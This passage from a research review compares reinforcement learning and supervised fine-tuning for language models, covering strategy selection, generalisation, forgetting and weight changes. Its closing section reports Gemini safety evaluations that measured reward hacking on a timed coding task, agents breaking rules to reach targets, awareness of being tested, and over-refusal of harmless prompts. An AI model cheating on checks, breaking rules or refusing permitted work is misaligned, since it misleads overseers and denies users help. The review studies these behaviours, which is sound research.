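Small experiments can give a clearer answer, because researchers can control which strategies the model knows before RL. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used arithmetic puzzles on the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around after 10. Each puzzle gives the numbers new names, so ordinary arithmetic from pretraining helps less. In an evaluation puzzle, the model gets a starting number and applies a list of operations to it. In an inversion puzzle, it gets the result and must find the starting number. Working forwards through the list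 suits evaluation and working backwards suits inversion, although each strategy can in principle solve both.

They ran SFT on three copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using puzzles of two to five steps. One copy was trained on only forward solutions, one on only backward solutions, and one on a mixture. All three then solved about 80% of new puzzles of that length. Each single-strategy model was nearly perfect on one kind of puzzle and poor on the other. The mixed model picked a strategy at random, often the wrong one.

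The table shows their accuracy on longer puzzles, of six to nine steps.

| Solutions in the SFT data | After SFT | After RL on short puzzles | After RL on long puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Mixed | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 steps of RL, the mixed model learned to work forwards on evaluation puzzles and backwards on inversion puzzles. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection, and it accounted for most of the gain. Strategy improvement, which means getting better at a strategy the model already has, took longer. It is easiest to see in the backward-only model, which had no other strategy to select. Its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on long inversion puzzles but stayed at about 12% on evaluation puzzles.

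Improvement also required RL on puzzles harder than those used in SFT. RL on short puzzles made both single-strategy models worse at long puzzles, and it helped the mixed model only by improving its choice of strategy.

RL can seem to teach a model a new habit when it is only selecting an existing one. When 90% of the RL puzzles were evaluation puzzles, the mixed model came to use forward reasoning in about 90% of its solutions. Someone who looked only at these counts might conclude that RL had taught the model to reason forwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that selection may also explain why backtracking became so common in DeepSeek-R1.

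Whether RL can teach a model to combine skills is more disputed. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model separate functions f and g, and found that RL could then teach it to compute f(g(x)), which they had withheld until then. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained puzzles together so that each answer fed into the next. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five, but only when the SFT data included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual puzzles.

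Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that such results conflict only if we ignore what the model could do beforehand. Qu proposes measuring how often a model samples a complete solution and how well it performs each component skill on its own. A model that does well on both can improve through ordinary RL. If the skills are missing, it probably needs more supervised data first. If it has the skills but almost never samples a complete solution, the outcome depends on whether it ever samples one during RL that can be rewarded.

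In Qu's tests on three small models, some checkpoints performed every skill reliably but did not improve under RL, because no complete solution appeared during training. A modest amount of SFT on combined tasks made complete solutions possible, and RL then brought large gains.

### How likely the right answer must be at the start

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, directly changed how likely models were to produce an exact film quote, about life being like a box of chocolates, before RL. They tested each model unmodified, after SFT that included the quote, and after training that pushed the model away from it. They then ran RL with a reward for producing the whole quote.

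| Model | Unmodified, before RL | Unmodified, after RL | Helpful SFT, before RL | Helpful SFT, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

After training against the quote, every model produced it 0% of the time, both before and after RL. This included the largest model, so size didn't make up for missing coverage.

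Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's text into the quote, and the success rate of the unmodified Qwen3 1.7B rose to nearly 50%. They also tried one problem from AIME 2025 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved it 3.92% of the time. RL with a pass-or-fail reward raised this rate to only 10.2%, while RL with credit from another language model for each of five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%.

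They conclude that the limit comes from sparse rewards, not from RL itself, and that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour the base model almost never produces. I don't think the AIME result supports a claim that strong.

A model that succeeds 3.92% of the time has a more than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by the pass@k standard it already had the ability. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model away from the answer until its success rate was 0%, partial credit taught it some of the intermediate steps but never the full solution. The judge also had to know those steps in advance. Still, partial credit did get the model past a point where pass-or-fail RL had stalled.

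Experiments with random rewards are more evidence that some gains come from selection. Clay and colleagues ran RL on 100 mathematics problems with rewards unrelated to correctness, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved. They attribute this to the model sampling its likely answers most often, so that those answers are rewarded most often, which helps if they are already correct. The same kind of training cut an OLMo 3 model's accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%. With a broad set of 10,000 prompts, Qwen gained little on one benchmark and got worse on another. A Qwen model's improvement in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the reward.

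### What pretraining contributes

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to vary pretraining and RL together. They pretrained models on human games, ran SFT on written-out searches through possible moves, and then ran RL on puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move in the solution was correct and 0 otherwise. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted the formula

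R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

Here R is pass@1 after RL, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the compute used for RL. C_ref is a fixed reference value of C, so f(L) is pass@1 when C equals C_ref, and g(N, T) is the gain in pass@1 from each tenfold increase in C.

Pretraining loss predicted the ranking of the models after RL almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99 in absolute value at the highest reference amount. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. The formula applies only before scores start to level off. Within that range, it implies that RL's share of the budget should rise as the budget grows, from about 20% where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is. Shen and colleagues found the same link between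 pretraining and RL in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

For the larger chess models, RL raised pass@1 but left pass@16 almost unchanged, and extra pretraining often improved pass@16 more. Shen and colleagues looked at individual moves to find out why. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

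They call the rise of these unlikely correct moves "tail discovery". Some weren't very rare, since a move with a probability of 4% has about an even chance of appearing in 16 attempts. Others may have been far less likely. RL can evidently do more than make a model's most likely answer even more likely, but these results don't show that it finds moves the model could never have sampled.

### Separating RL from its data

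During RL, a model trains on its own answers to prompts that developers often choose for their difficulty. This data might be just as useful without RL. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tested this by comparing RL with rejection sampling.

RL led by 10.9 percentage points on a curated set of prompts. Drawing fresh answers from the current model over three rounds of rejection sampling recovered 3.2 of those points, or about 30% of the gap. The choice of prompts didn't explain the rest. RL also led by 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on mixed ones, with equal numbers of rollouts. Rejection sampling did worse on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set.

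The failures that rejection sampling discards may account for much of the remaining gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. It also covers only one base model and one family of synthetic tasks.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) suggests another reason for RL's advantage when the scores come from a reward model. If judging an answer is easier than writing one, a simple reward model can be learned fairly easily from preference data. RL then has to search only among policies that are best according to some simple reward model, which takes less data than searching among all policies.

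### Why the best SFT score can be a poor start for RL

The three arithmetic models were about equally accurate on short puzzles after SFT, but after RL on long ones they scored 51%, 58% and 96%. Zhang and colleagues found that some SFT methods with better scores led to worse results after RL. They attribute this to a mismatch between the SFT data and what the model itself writes.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a model a step even if the model would almost never continue from it as the example does. Learning such a step is little help during reinforcement learning (RL). A method called PEAR gives these steps less weight. Weighting each step only by its own probability ignores the continuation and works less well. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy in mathematics after RL was 18% with this simpler weighting, 23% with ordinary SFT and 26% with PEAR.

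The mismatch hurt a small model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1 the most. It was trained further on another model's solutions and then with RL, and averaged 14% in mathematics when the further training was ordinary SFT and 39% when it used PEAR. Ordinary SFT can still be far better than none. On one set of logic puzzles, Qwen3 8B reached 15.0% with RL alone, 53.3% with ordinary SFT before RL, and 61.7% with PEAR before RL.

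Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that high SFT scores can also come from data that is too simple or too uniform. They found that pass@k at large k and loss on held-out examples predicted RL results much better than SFT scores did. But Zhang and colleagues found that pass@k didn't always rank their SFT methods correctly, so developers may still have to run some RL to find the best checkpoint.

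SFT can prepare a model for RL without teaching it to solve the task. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that SFT on just eight corrupted examples, which kept only the form of a solution, led to 69.3% accuracy after RL, higher than RL alone achieved. Across the SFT variants tested, accuracy before RL did not correlate significantly with accuracy after it. *ACLArena* (2026) describes a similar role for SFT in training agents. When a model started RL on search tasks without SFT, it produced fewer validly formatted outputs and ran out of space more often.

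*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that SFT helps later RL mainly when the base model is weak and can do harm when it is strong. The survey also mentions that some methods seemed to beat SFT followed by RL only because of bugs in the training software. After researchers fixed the bugs, SFT followed by RL did best.

One way to prepare a model for RL is to train directly for coverage. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) drops examples once the model has fitted them, so the rest of training concentrates on answers to which the model still assigns low probability.

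### How the gains divide within a task

A model may need SFT before RL and still gain little from SFT. *Dissecting Post-Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studied models that convert PDF documents into structured text. SFT made almost no difference, especially on complex tables and formulas, while RL brought substantial gains. With SFT, the models mainly learned the predictable parts of the output, such as a table's markup, but still had trouble getting the contents of the cells right. The RL reward depended on the accuracy of the whole result, so a correctly formatted table with wrong numbers would score badly.

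In search agents, however, some of the gain from RL comes from formatting. In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) split the work of answering a question into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again or answer, writing the search query, and writing the final answer. They tested all 16 ways of dividing these roles between the versions of an agent from before and after RL. They credited each role with its Shapley value, which is the average gain from handing that role to the RL-trained version, over every order in which the roles could be handed over.

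The table shows results for three models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Model | Accuracy before and after RL | Reasoning | Decision | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B base | 15.8% → 45.2% | 70% | 7% | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 25.5% → 48.2% | 40% | 9% | 13% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 12.7% → 28.8% | −23% | 41% | 16% | 66% |

A negative share means that handing over the role lowered accuracy on average. Better queries accounted for at most 16% of the gain in any model. For the 7B model, the large share for the final answer came mostly from format. When Chandradevan and colleagues accepted correct answers that didn't match the expected wording exactly, that share fell from 38% to −5%. For the Llama model, the gain in answers persisted under more lenient scoring, so the content of the answers had improved too.

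The agents didn't learn to judge when they had found enough evidence, either. Stopping them after the best fixed number of searches per question gave almost the same accuracy as letting them decide. In the Qwen models that Chandradevan and colleagues tested further, reasoning made the largest difference. Giving the original model the passages that the RL-trained version had found added at most 3 points, whereas letting the RL-trained version do the reasoning added 11 to 22.

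## How far each method generalises and what it makes a model forget

Most of the experiments so far tested a model on the kind of problem it had trained on. Developers also need to know whether a skill still works when the task changes, and whether learning it damages skills the model already had. RL has a reputation for doing better than SFT on both counts. Much of its reputation for generalising better comes from comparisons with SFT on poor data. The evidence that RL causes less forgetting is stronger, but this benefit seems to come more from training on the model's own text than from the reward.

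### Changing the rules after training

In the best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks. In a card game called GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gives the new values. In the other task, V-IRL, the model follows directions through real city streets. It learns to move by compass directions such as "northeast", and the test replaces these with relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

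Chu and colleagues started with some SFT, then continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute. The table shows the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
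| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The pattern was the same for changes in appearance. After training on black suits, RL raised success on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised the score on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, and SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

Under the changed rules, scores fell far more after SFT than they rose after RL, which gained only 3.5 points in the text card game. That gain also depended on letting the model revise its answers after a checking program commented on each attempt. With ten rounds of checking, RL raised the score under the new rules by about 6 points, but with one round it raised it by only 0.5.

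When Chu and colleagues ran RL directly on the base model, without SFT, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program couldn't extract a solution. A checkpoint that had been through too much SFT kept playing by the old rule even after RL.

### How much of the gap comes from the supervised data

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tracked performance on the same card game throughout SFT. Success under the new rule rose and then fell, while success under the training rule kept rising. Under the new rule, the Llama model peaked at 17.5% and had fallen to 9.0% when RL began. RL brought it back to 15.4%. A Qwen model fell from 19.7% to 17.1%, and RL returned it to 19.7%.

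RL therefore recovered about three quarters of what Llama had lost and nearly everything Qwen had lost, but neither model beat its best SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly repairs damage from excessive SFT, though it couldn't repair the most overtrained checkpoints. However, all of these percentages are consistent with a test of only 234 hands, in which case Qwen's entire drop was about six hands.

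In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute this damage from SFT to the training prompts. If every prompt says that a jack counts as 10, the model can ignore that sentence and still fit the data perfectly. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT on bare answers, a Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the usual move names and none when the prompt renamed the moves. In a further test, the prompt renamed the moves but the scoring program still accepted only the old names. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, which showed that it could still plan a route but was ignoring the instructions.

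They tried two changes to the data. One varied the prompts, for instance by giving the four moves random new names in each example. The other replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | Sokoban as trained | Moves renamed as numbers | Bigger grid, two boxes | Card game as trained | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
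| SFT on bare answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 89% | 29% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts almost solved renamed moves but did not help with the rule change that Chu and colleagues had used. It took worked reasoning to improve results on that change, which requires arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. With both varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT beat RL nearly everywhere. The main exception was a Llama model on five-card hands, where RL reached 37% and the best SFT result was 23%.

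There are several reasons for caution. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from another Qwen model, which they had already trained with RL on the same tasks, and kept only its correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on a skill that generalises, but RL helped to produce the training text. The RL baseline was also weak in places, with Llama solving only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles. Finally, Lin and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for each method by its test scores, which would hide any late decline like the one Jin and colleagues saw.

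### Longer training on better data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested the slogan on ordinary reasoning tasks. They trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model was much better at mathematics but only slightly better at programming and science, and worse at following instructions. This matched earlier reports that SFT generalises poorly.

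Ren and colleagues continued training for eight passes over the data. Many scores outside mathematics fell at first, then rose above the base model's. Programming went from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. Answers grew longer early in training, then shorter. The researchers think the model first imitates the surface features of long reasoning, following unproductive paths, and only later learns to check its work.

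This result differs from the card game, where more SFT made things worse, because the data were very different. Long solutions to varied problems are hard to fit, so stopping early leaves the model undertrained, whereas a model can fit bare answers to a fixed prompt quickly and then overfit. Ren and colleagues also caused overfitting when they doubled the number of passes and kept the learning rate high throughout, and even mathematics scores fell.

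Their other comparisons show how much the outcome depends on the data and the model:

- When they used short human-written solutions to the same problems, some with missing steps, the programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%.
- Long solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised the science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. The game teaches hardly any science, so the model probably learned habits such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end.
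- Eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000 with the same number of training steps, by 59.9% to 46.8% on the science questions.
- A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little from the standard data and got worse on some tests.

Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They used the same model, problems and number of updates for both methods, but not the same amount of computing, and they don't claim that SFT is better in general. But models also complied with harmful requests more often after the same SFT.

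Models generalise better from some correct solutions than from others. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that a model fitted solutions from DeepSeek-R1 more closely than solutions from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but generalised worse from them. Removing solutions that kept branching into new approaches improved generalisation. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the gap between RL and SFT as a problem with the data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples.

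"SFT memorises" is thus a fair description of SFT on bare answers to prompts that never change, but not of SFT on varied prompts with good worked reasoning, at least for models large enough to learn from it. The best worked reasoning usually comes from models trained with RL. Ren and colleagues got similar results using solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

### The case that KL divergence predicts forgetting

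Training on a new task can damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either SFT or RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested the model on benchmarks of unrelated skills, such as general knowledge and programming.

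A method can appear to cause forgetting just because its learning rate was too high, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method could reach. With RL, old skills hardly changed as the new one improved. With SFT, the old skills got worse as the new one improved, and the trade-off was steepest in mathematics. There was a similar difference between the methods when a robot-control model was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. Using a larger model didn't help, since SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

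Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. RL runs on language models take a lot of compute, so they built a toy version. A small network learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and then trained further on the digits alone. The new task was only to tell even from odd, so for a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct. Like most language tasks, this one has many equally good solutions. RL let the network settle on any of them, while the labels in SFT imposed one, for example by calling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

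Forgetting of the clothing task followed a single curve for both methods when they plotted it against

KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over inputs from the new task,

where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it, and changes in the network's internal activations explained about half. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%. Developers could use this measure during training without having any data from the old tasks.

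The most important test was an intervention, because a correlation doesn't show that the divergence itself matters. For each digit, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the original network's probabilities. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. So SFT need not cause more forgetting than RL if its targets are close enough to what the model already does. SFT on data from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

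### Why RL stays close to the original model

The three-answer example from earlier shows what such a target looks like. The model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong answer 0.1. Suppose we sample from the model and keep only correct answers. The two then appear with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Write p for the original model, S for the set of correct answers and q for any policy that is always correct. Then

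KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p given S) − ln p(S).

The last term is the same for every q, so the divergence is smallest when q equals p given S, which is the filtered distribution. The minimum here is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. A policy that always writes answer 2 is also always correct, but its divergence from the original is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. SFT on a dataset containing only answer 2 would train the model toward that policy.

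Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with pass-or-fail rewards, treated as repeated rounds of filtering and refitting, ends at the correct policy closest to the original. The proof requires each round to fit the filtered answers exactly, or with errors that shrink quickly. The small steps of plain RL don't meet that condition in this example, so the proof is compatible with the rich-get-richer result, under which plain RL slowly drops answer 2 altogether. In theory, RL ends up 0.51 nats from the original, which is further than necessary but much closer than 1.20. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that neural networks don't strictly satisfy the proof's other conditions. The proof helps explain why RL tends to stay close to the original policy, but it doesn't guarantee that RL finds the closest solution.

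### The reward or the model's own text

RL differs from SFT in at least two ways that might protect old skills. The model trains on its own current answers, and it learns from failures as well as successes. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, and Shenfeld and colleagues ran experiments that separate the effects of these two differences.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general knowledge questions or play Countdown. For SFT, they used correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

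| Model and task | Gain from SFT | Drop after SFT | Gain from RL | Drop after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

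SFT improved the model's instruction following more, but it also made the model forget more in every case. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data.

The KL penalty wasn't the main reason RL did better. Chen and colleagues removed it and got similar results, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that uses the raw reward in place of the advantage. Models trained with it learned less but forgot roughly as little.

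Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry questions to test whether learning from wrong answers affects forgetting. Models trained with a version of RL that ignored wrong answers forgot as little as those trained with GRPO. SimPO, a form of preference optimisation, made wrong answers less likely but used text from other models, and models trained with it forgot about as much as those trained with SFT. The next table combines both groups' experiments.

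| Method | Who wrote the text | What happens to failures | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Made less likely | Little |
| RL on successes only | The current model | Ignored | Little |
| Iterative SFT | The model at the start of each pass | Discarded | Little |
| Self-SFT | The model before training | Discarded | Heavy |
| SFT | Another model | None in the data | Heavy |
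| SimPO | Other models | Made less likely | Heavy |

Forgetting varies with the second column of the table, not the third. Lai and colleagues had attributed RL's lower forgetting to the way it weights answers by their advantage, but both sets of experiments are evidence against that explanation. However, every method with little forgetting still uses some form of reward, since a check decides which answers to reinforce. On-policy distillation replaces this check with a teacher model, so it offers a further test.

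When Chen and colleagues used self-SFT to train a small Llama model on knowledge questions, the model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for RL. It also moved much further from the original model, with a divergence of 39 compared with 4. This result is surprising because self-SFT trains on correct answers sampled from the original model. These are the closest possible target, so by the KL account, training on them should cause very little forgetting.

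A likely reason is that the target was close but the sample was small. The data contained at most five answers to each question, and each pass of SFT makes those exact answers more likely. If the model samples fresh answers and all of them are correct, the updates from different answers cancel out on average, and the model does not change. Iterative SFT gets some of this benefit by drawing new answers at the start of each pass, which takes considerably less compute than sampling at every step. It reached the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved during an RL run also did nearly as well as RL.

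Chen and colleagues doubt that KL divergence fully explains forgetting. When they trained a small Qwen model on knowledge questions, self-SFT produced a smaller divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (3.0 compared with 9.2) but slightly more forgetting (a drop of 14.0 points compared with 11.9). Across all their runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Those runs covered tasks with divergences from 0.4 to over 1,200, which may have weakened the correlation, but the Qwen result came from a single task. KL divergence seems to separate RL from SFT well but to be less reliable for ranking different kinds of SFT.

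A simulation by Chen and colleagues offers another explanation of why RL preserves old skills. In Lambert's account, SFT minimises the KL divergence using samples from the target, while RL minimises it in the opposite direction using samples from the model. RL should then concentrate on one peak of the target distribution, which might be expected to cause forgetting. The simulation tested this with bell curves, using one peak for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. When the model had two curves, RL moved one towards the new task and left the other in place, while SFT took probability away from the old peak. The two-curve case is probably more realistic, because a language model already has many behaviours. But RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far enough from anything the model already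 did.

RL may appear to cause little forgetting partly because developers use it on tasks where the model already succeeds sometimes. Neither group tested models larger than 14 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain how a shift in the model's outputs on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

The disputes over generalisation and forgetting also have different answers. Training on text from other models taught skills that generalised well in experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues, but it caused heavy forgetting in experiments by Chen and colleagues. A developer could therefore see good results on new versions of a task even though training had damaged an unrelated ability.

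### What changes in the weights

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that the total change in a model's weights was roughly 10 to 100 times larger in SFT and distillation than in RL. The paper then used singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into components, each of which responds to one direction in the matrix's input and adds to one direction in its output.

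Cai and colleagues kept only the largest component of the change in each weight matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the original model. On average, the result had 99% of the accuracy of the RL-trained model on reasoning problems. Its share of the gain from RL is a little lower. For example, it would be 98% if the original model had been half as accurate as the RL-trained one. The same procedure didn't work for SFT or distillation, which needed many more components. The finding fits the earlier result that the smallest LoRA add-ons can match full RL training, although Cai and colleagues trained all the parameters and simplified the change afterwards.

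The main component also grew in a nearly straight line during training. Cai and colleagues used this to predict the final weights from an early part of the run, which made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the final reasoning performance.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the changes from every method they tried had full rank, meaning that no component was exactly zero. This complicates the idea that RL changes only a small part of the network, but it is compatible with the findings above because the many small components may contribute little to reasoning. The researchers also found that rounding explained an earlier report that RL leaves most weights untouched. Many of RL's updates were too small to register in the 16-bit number format used in training. With 32-bit numbers, performance was identical and the seemingly untouched weights changed too.

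Jin and colleagues decomposed the weight matrices rather than the changes to them. In the card game, SFT and RL both barely changed the components' sizes but rotated their directions. Restoring the directions of the largest 20% of components, or of all components in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of performance under the new rule. A follow-up, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), tried blocking such rotations during SFT by removing the part of each update that would affect selected directions. In preliminary tests, the model kept more of its performance under new rules late in training and had similar accuracy on the trained task.

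Cai and colleagues suggest that the simple structure of RL's weight changes may be why it causes less forgetting, but they didn't test this. The size of the weight change alone doesn't reliably predict forgetting, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that some large changes caused none while some small changes did.

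## Which training stage sets safety behaviour and values

Developers use post-training to shape a model's traits as well as its skills. A trait is a behavioural tendency that appears across many prompts, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user. In several recent experiments, SFT set most of the traits that researchers measured, and later training barely changed them. It is unclear whether RL could have changed them. SFT also may not be the only source of these traits, because SFT data often comes from models that have already been through RL.

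### Gemini with and without RL

The most direct comparison is Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal update its interpretability team published in June 2026. The team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data mixture. It then compared these SFT-only models with the production versions, which had also been through the rest of post-training, including RL.

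The comparison covered several kinds of behaviour, mostly with another AI model as the judge:

- In the alignment dilemmas, each model faced a difficult choice in a single prompt. The judge recorded how often it chose wrongly and how often it seemed aware of being in a test. The team also ran ODCV, an existing benchmark of whether agents break rules to reach a target.
- The refusal tests measured how often the models refused harmless prompts that looked harmful, and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones.
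- In the reward hacking test, the models had to speed up a program, and a script that they couldn't edit timed the result. The judge counted the rollouts in which a model cheated.
- The team also ran the models on 50,000 random, anonymised user prompts from AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and searched their reasoning and answers for a list of behaviours.

The SFT-only and production models were very similar across these tests, which the Google DeepMind team had not expected. The team concludes that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and plans to focus its interventions on SFT. It doesn't extend the claim to other model families and warns that later versions of Gemini may differ.

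The conclusion is that pretraining and SFT are jointly responsible, because the comparison can't separate their effects. As one reader of the update pointed out, separating them would require scores for the pretrained models before any SFT. If a pretrained Gemini already made the same choices in the dilemmas, SFT would have contributed little to them.

The test on user prompts could also miss real differences. The team says many of the behaviours its judges flagged are probably false positives. Suppose one model shows a behaviour in 0.2% of answers and the other in 0.1%, and the judge wrongly flags another 1% of answers from both. The measured rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%. With 50,000 answers from each model, this difference would fall within sampling error, even though the behaviour is twice as common in one model. The comparison is therefore better evidence about common behaviours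 than rare ones.

### Opinions on contested questions

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar pattern in much smaller models by tracking the opinions expressed in their answers through SFT and later training. The study started from four pretrained models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion.

To measure values, the researchers drew 550 questions on 11 topics from prompts written by people in 75 countries. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or took no side on the topic. The model's value on a topic is the set of these three probabilities, each averaged over all the answers. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the researchers'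 judgment 92% of the time.

SFT changed these averages quickly. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Most of this shift happened in the first 9% of training. After SFT on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutrality rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15.

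The difference matches the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so they could change a model's opinions without meaning to.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They tried DPO, SimPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO is an RL algorithm, and here it used a reward model trained on the same preferences. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on UltraFeedback.

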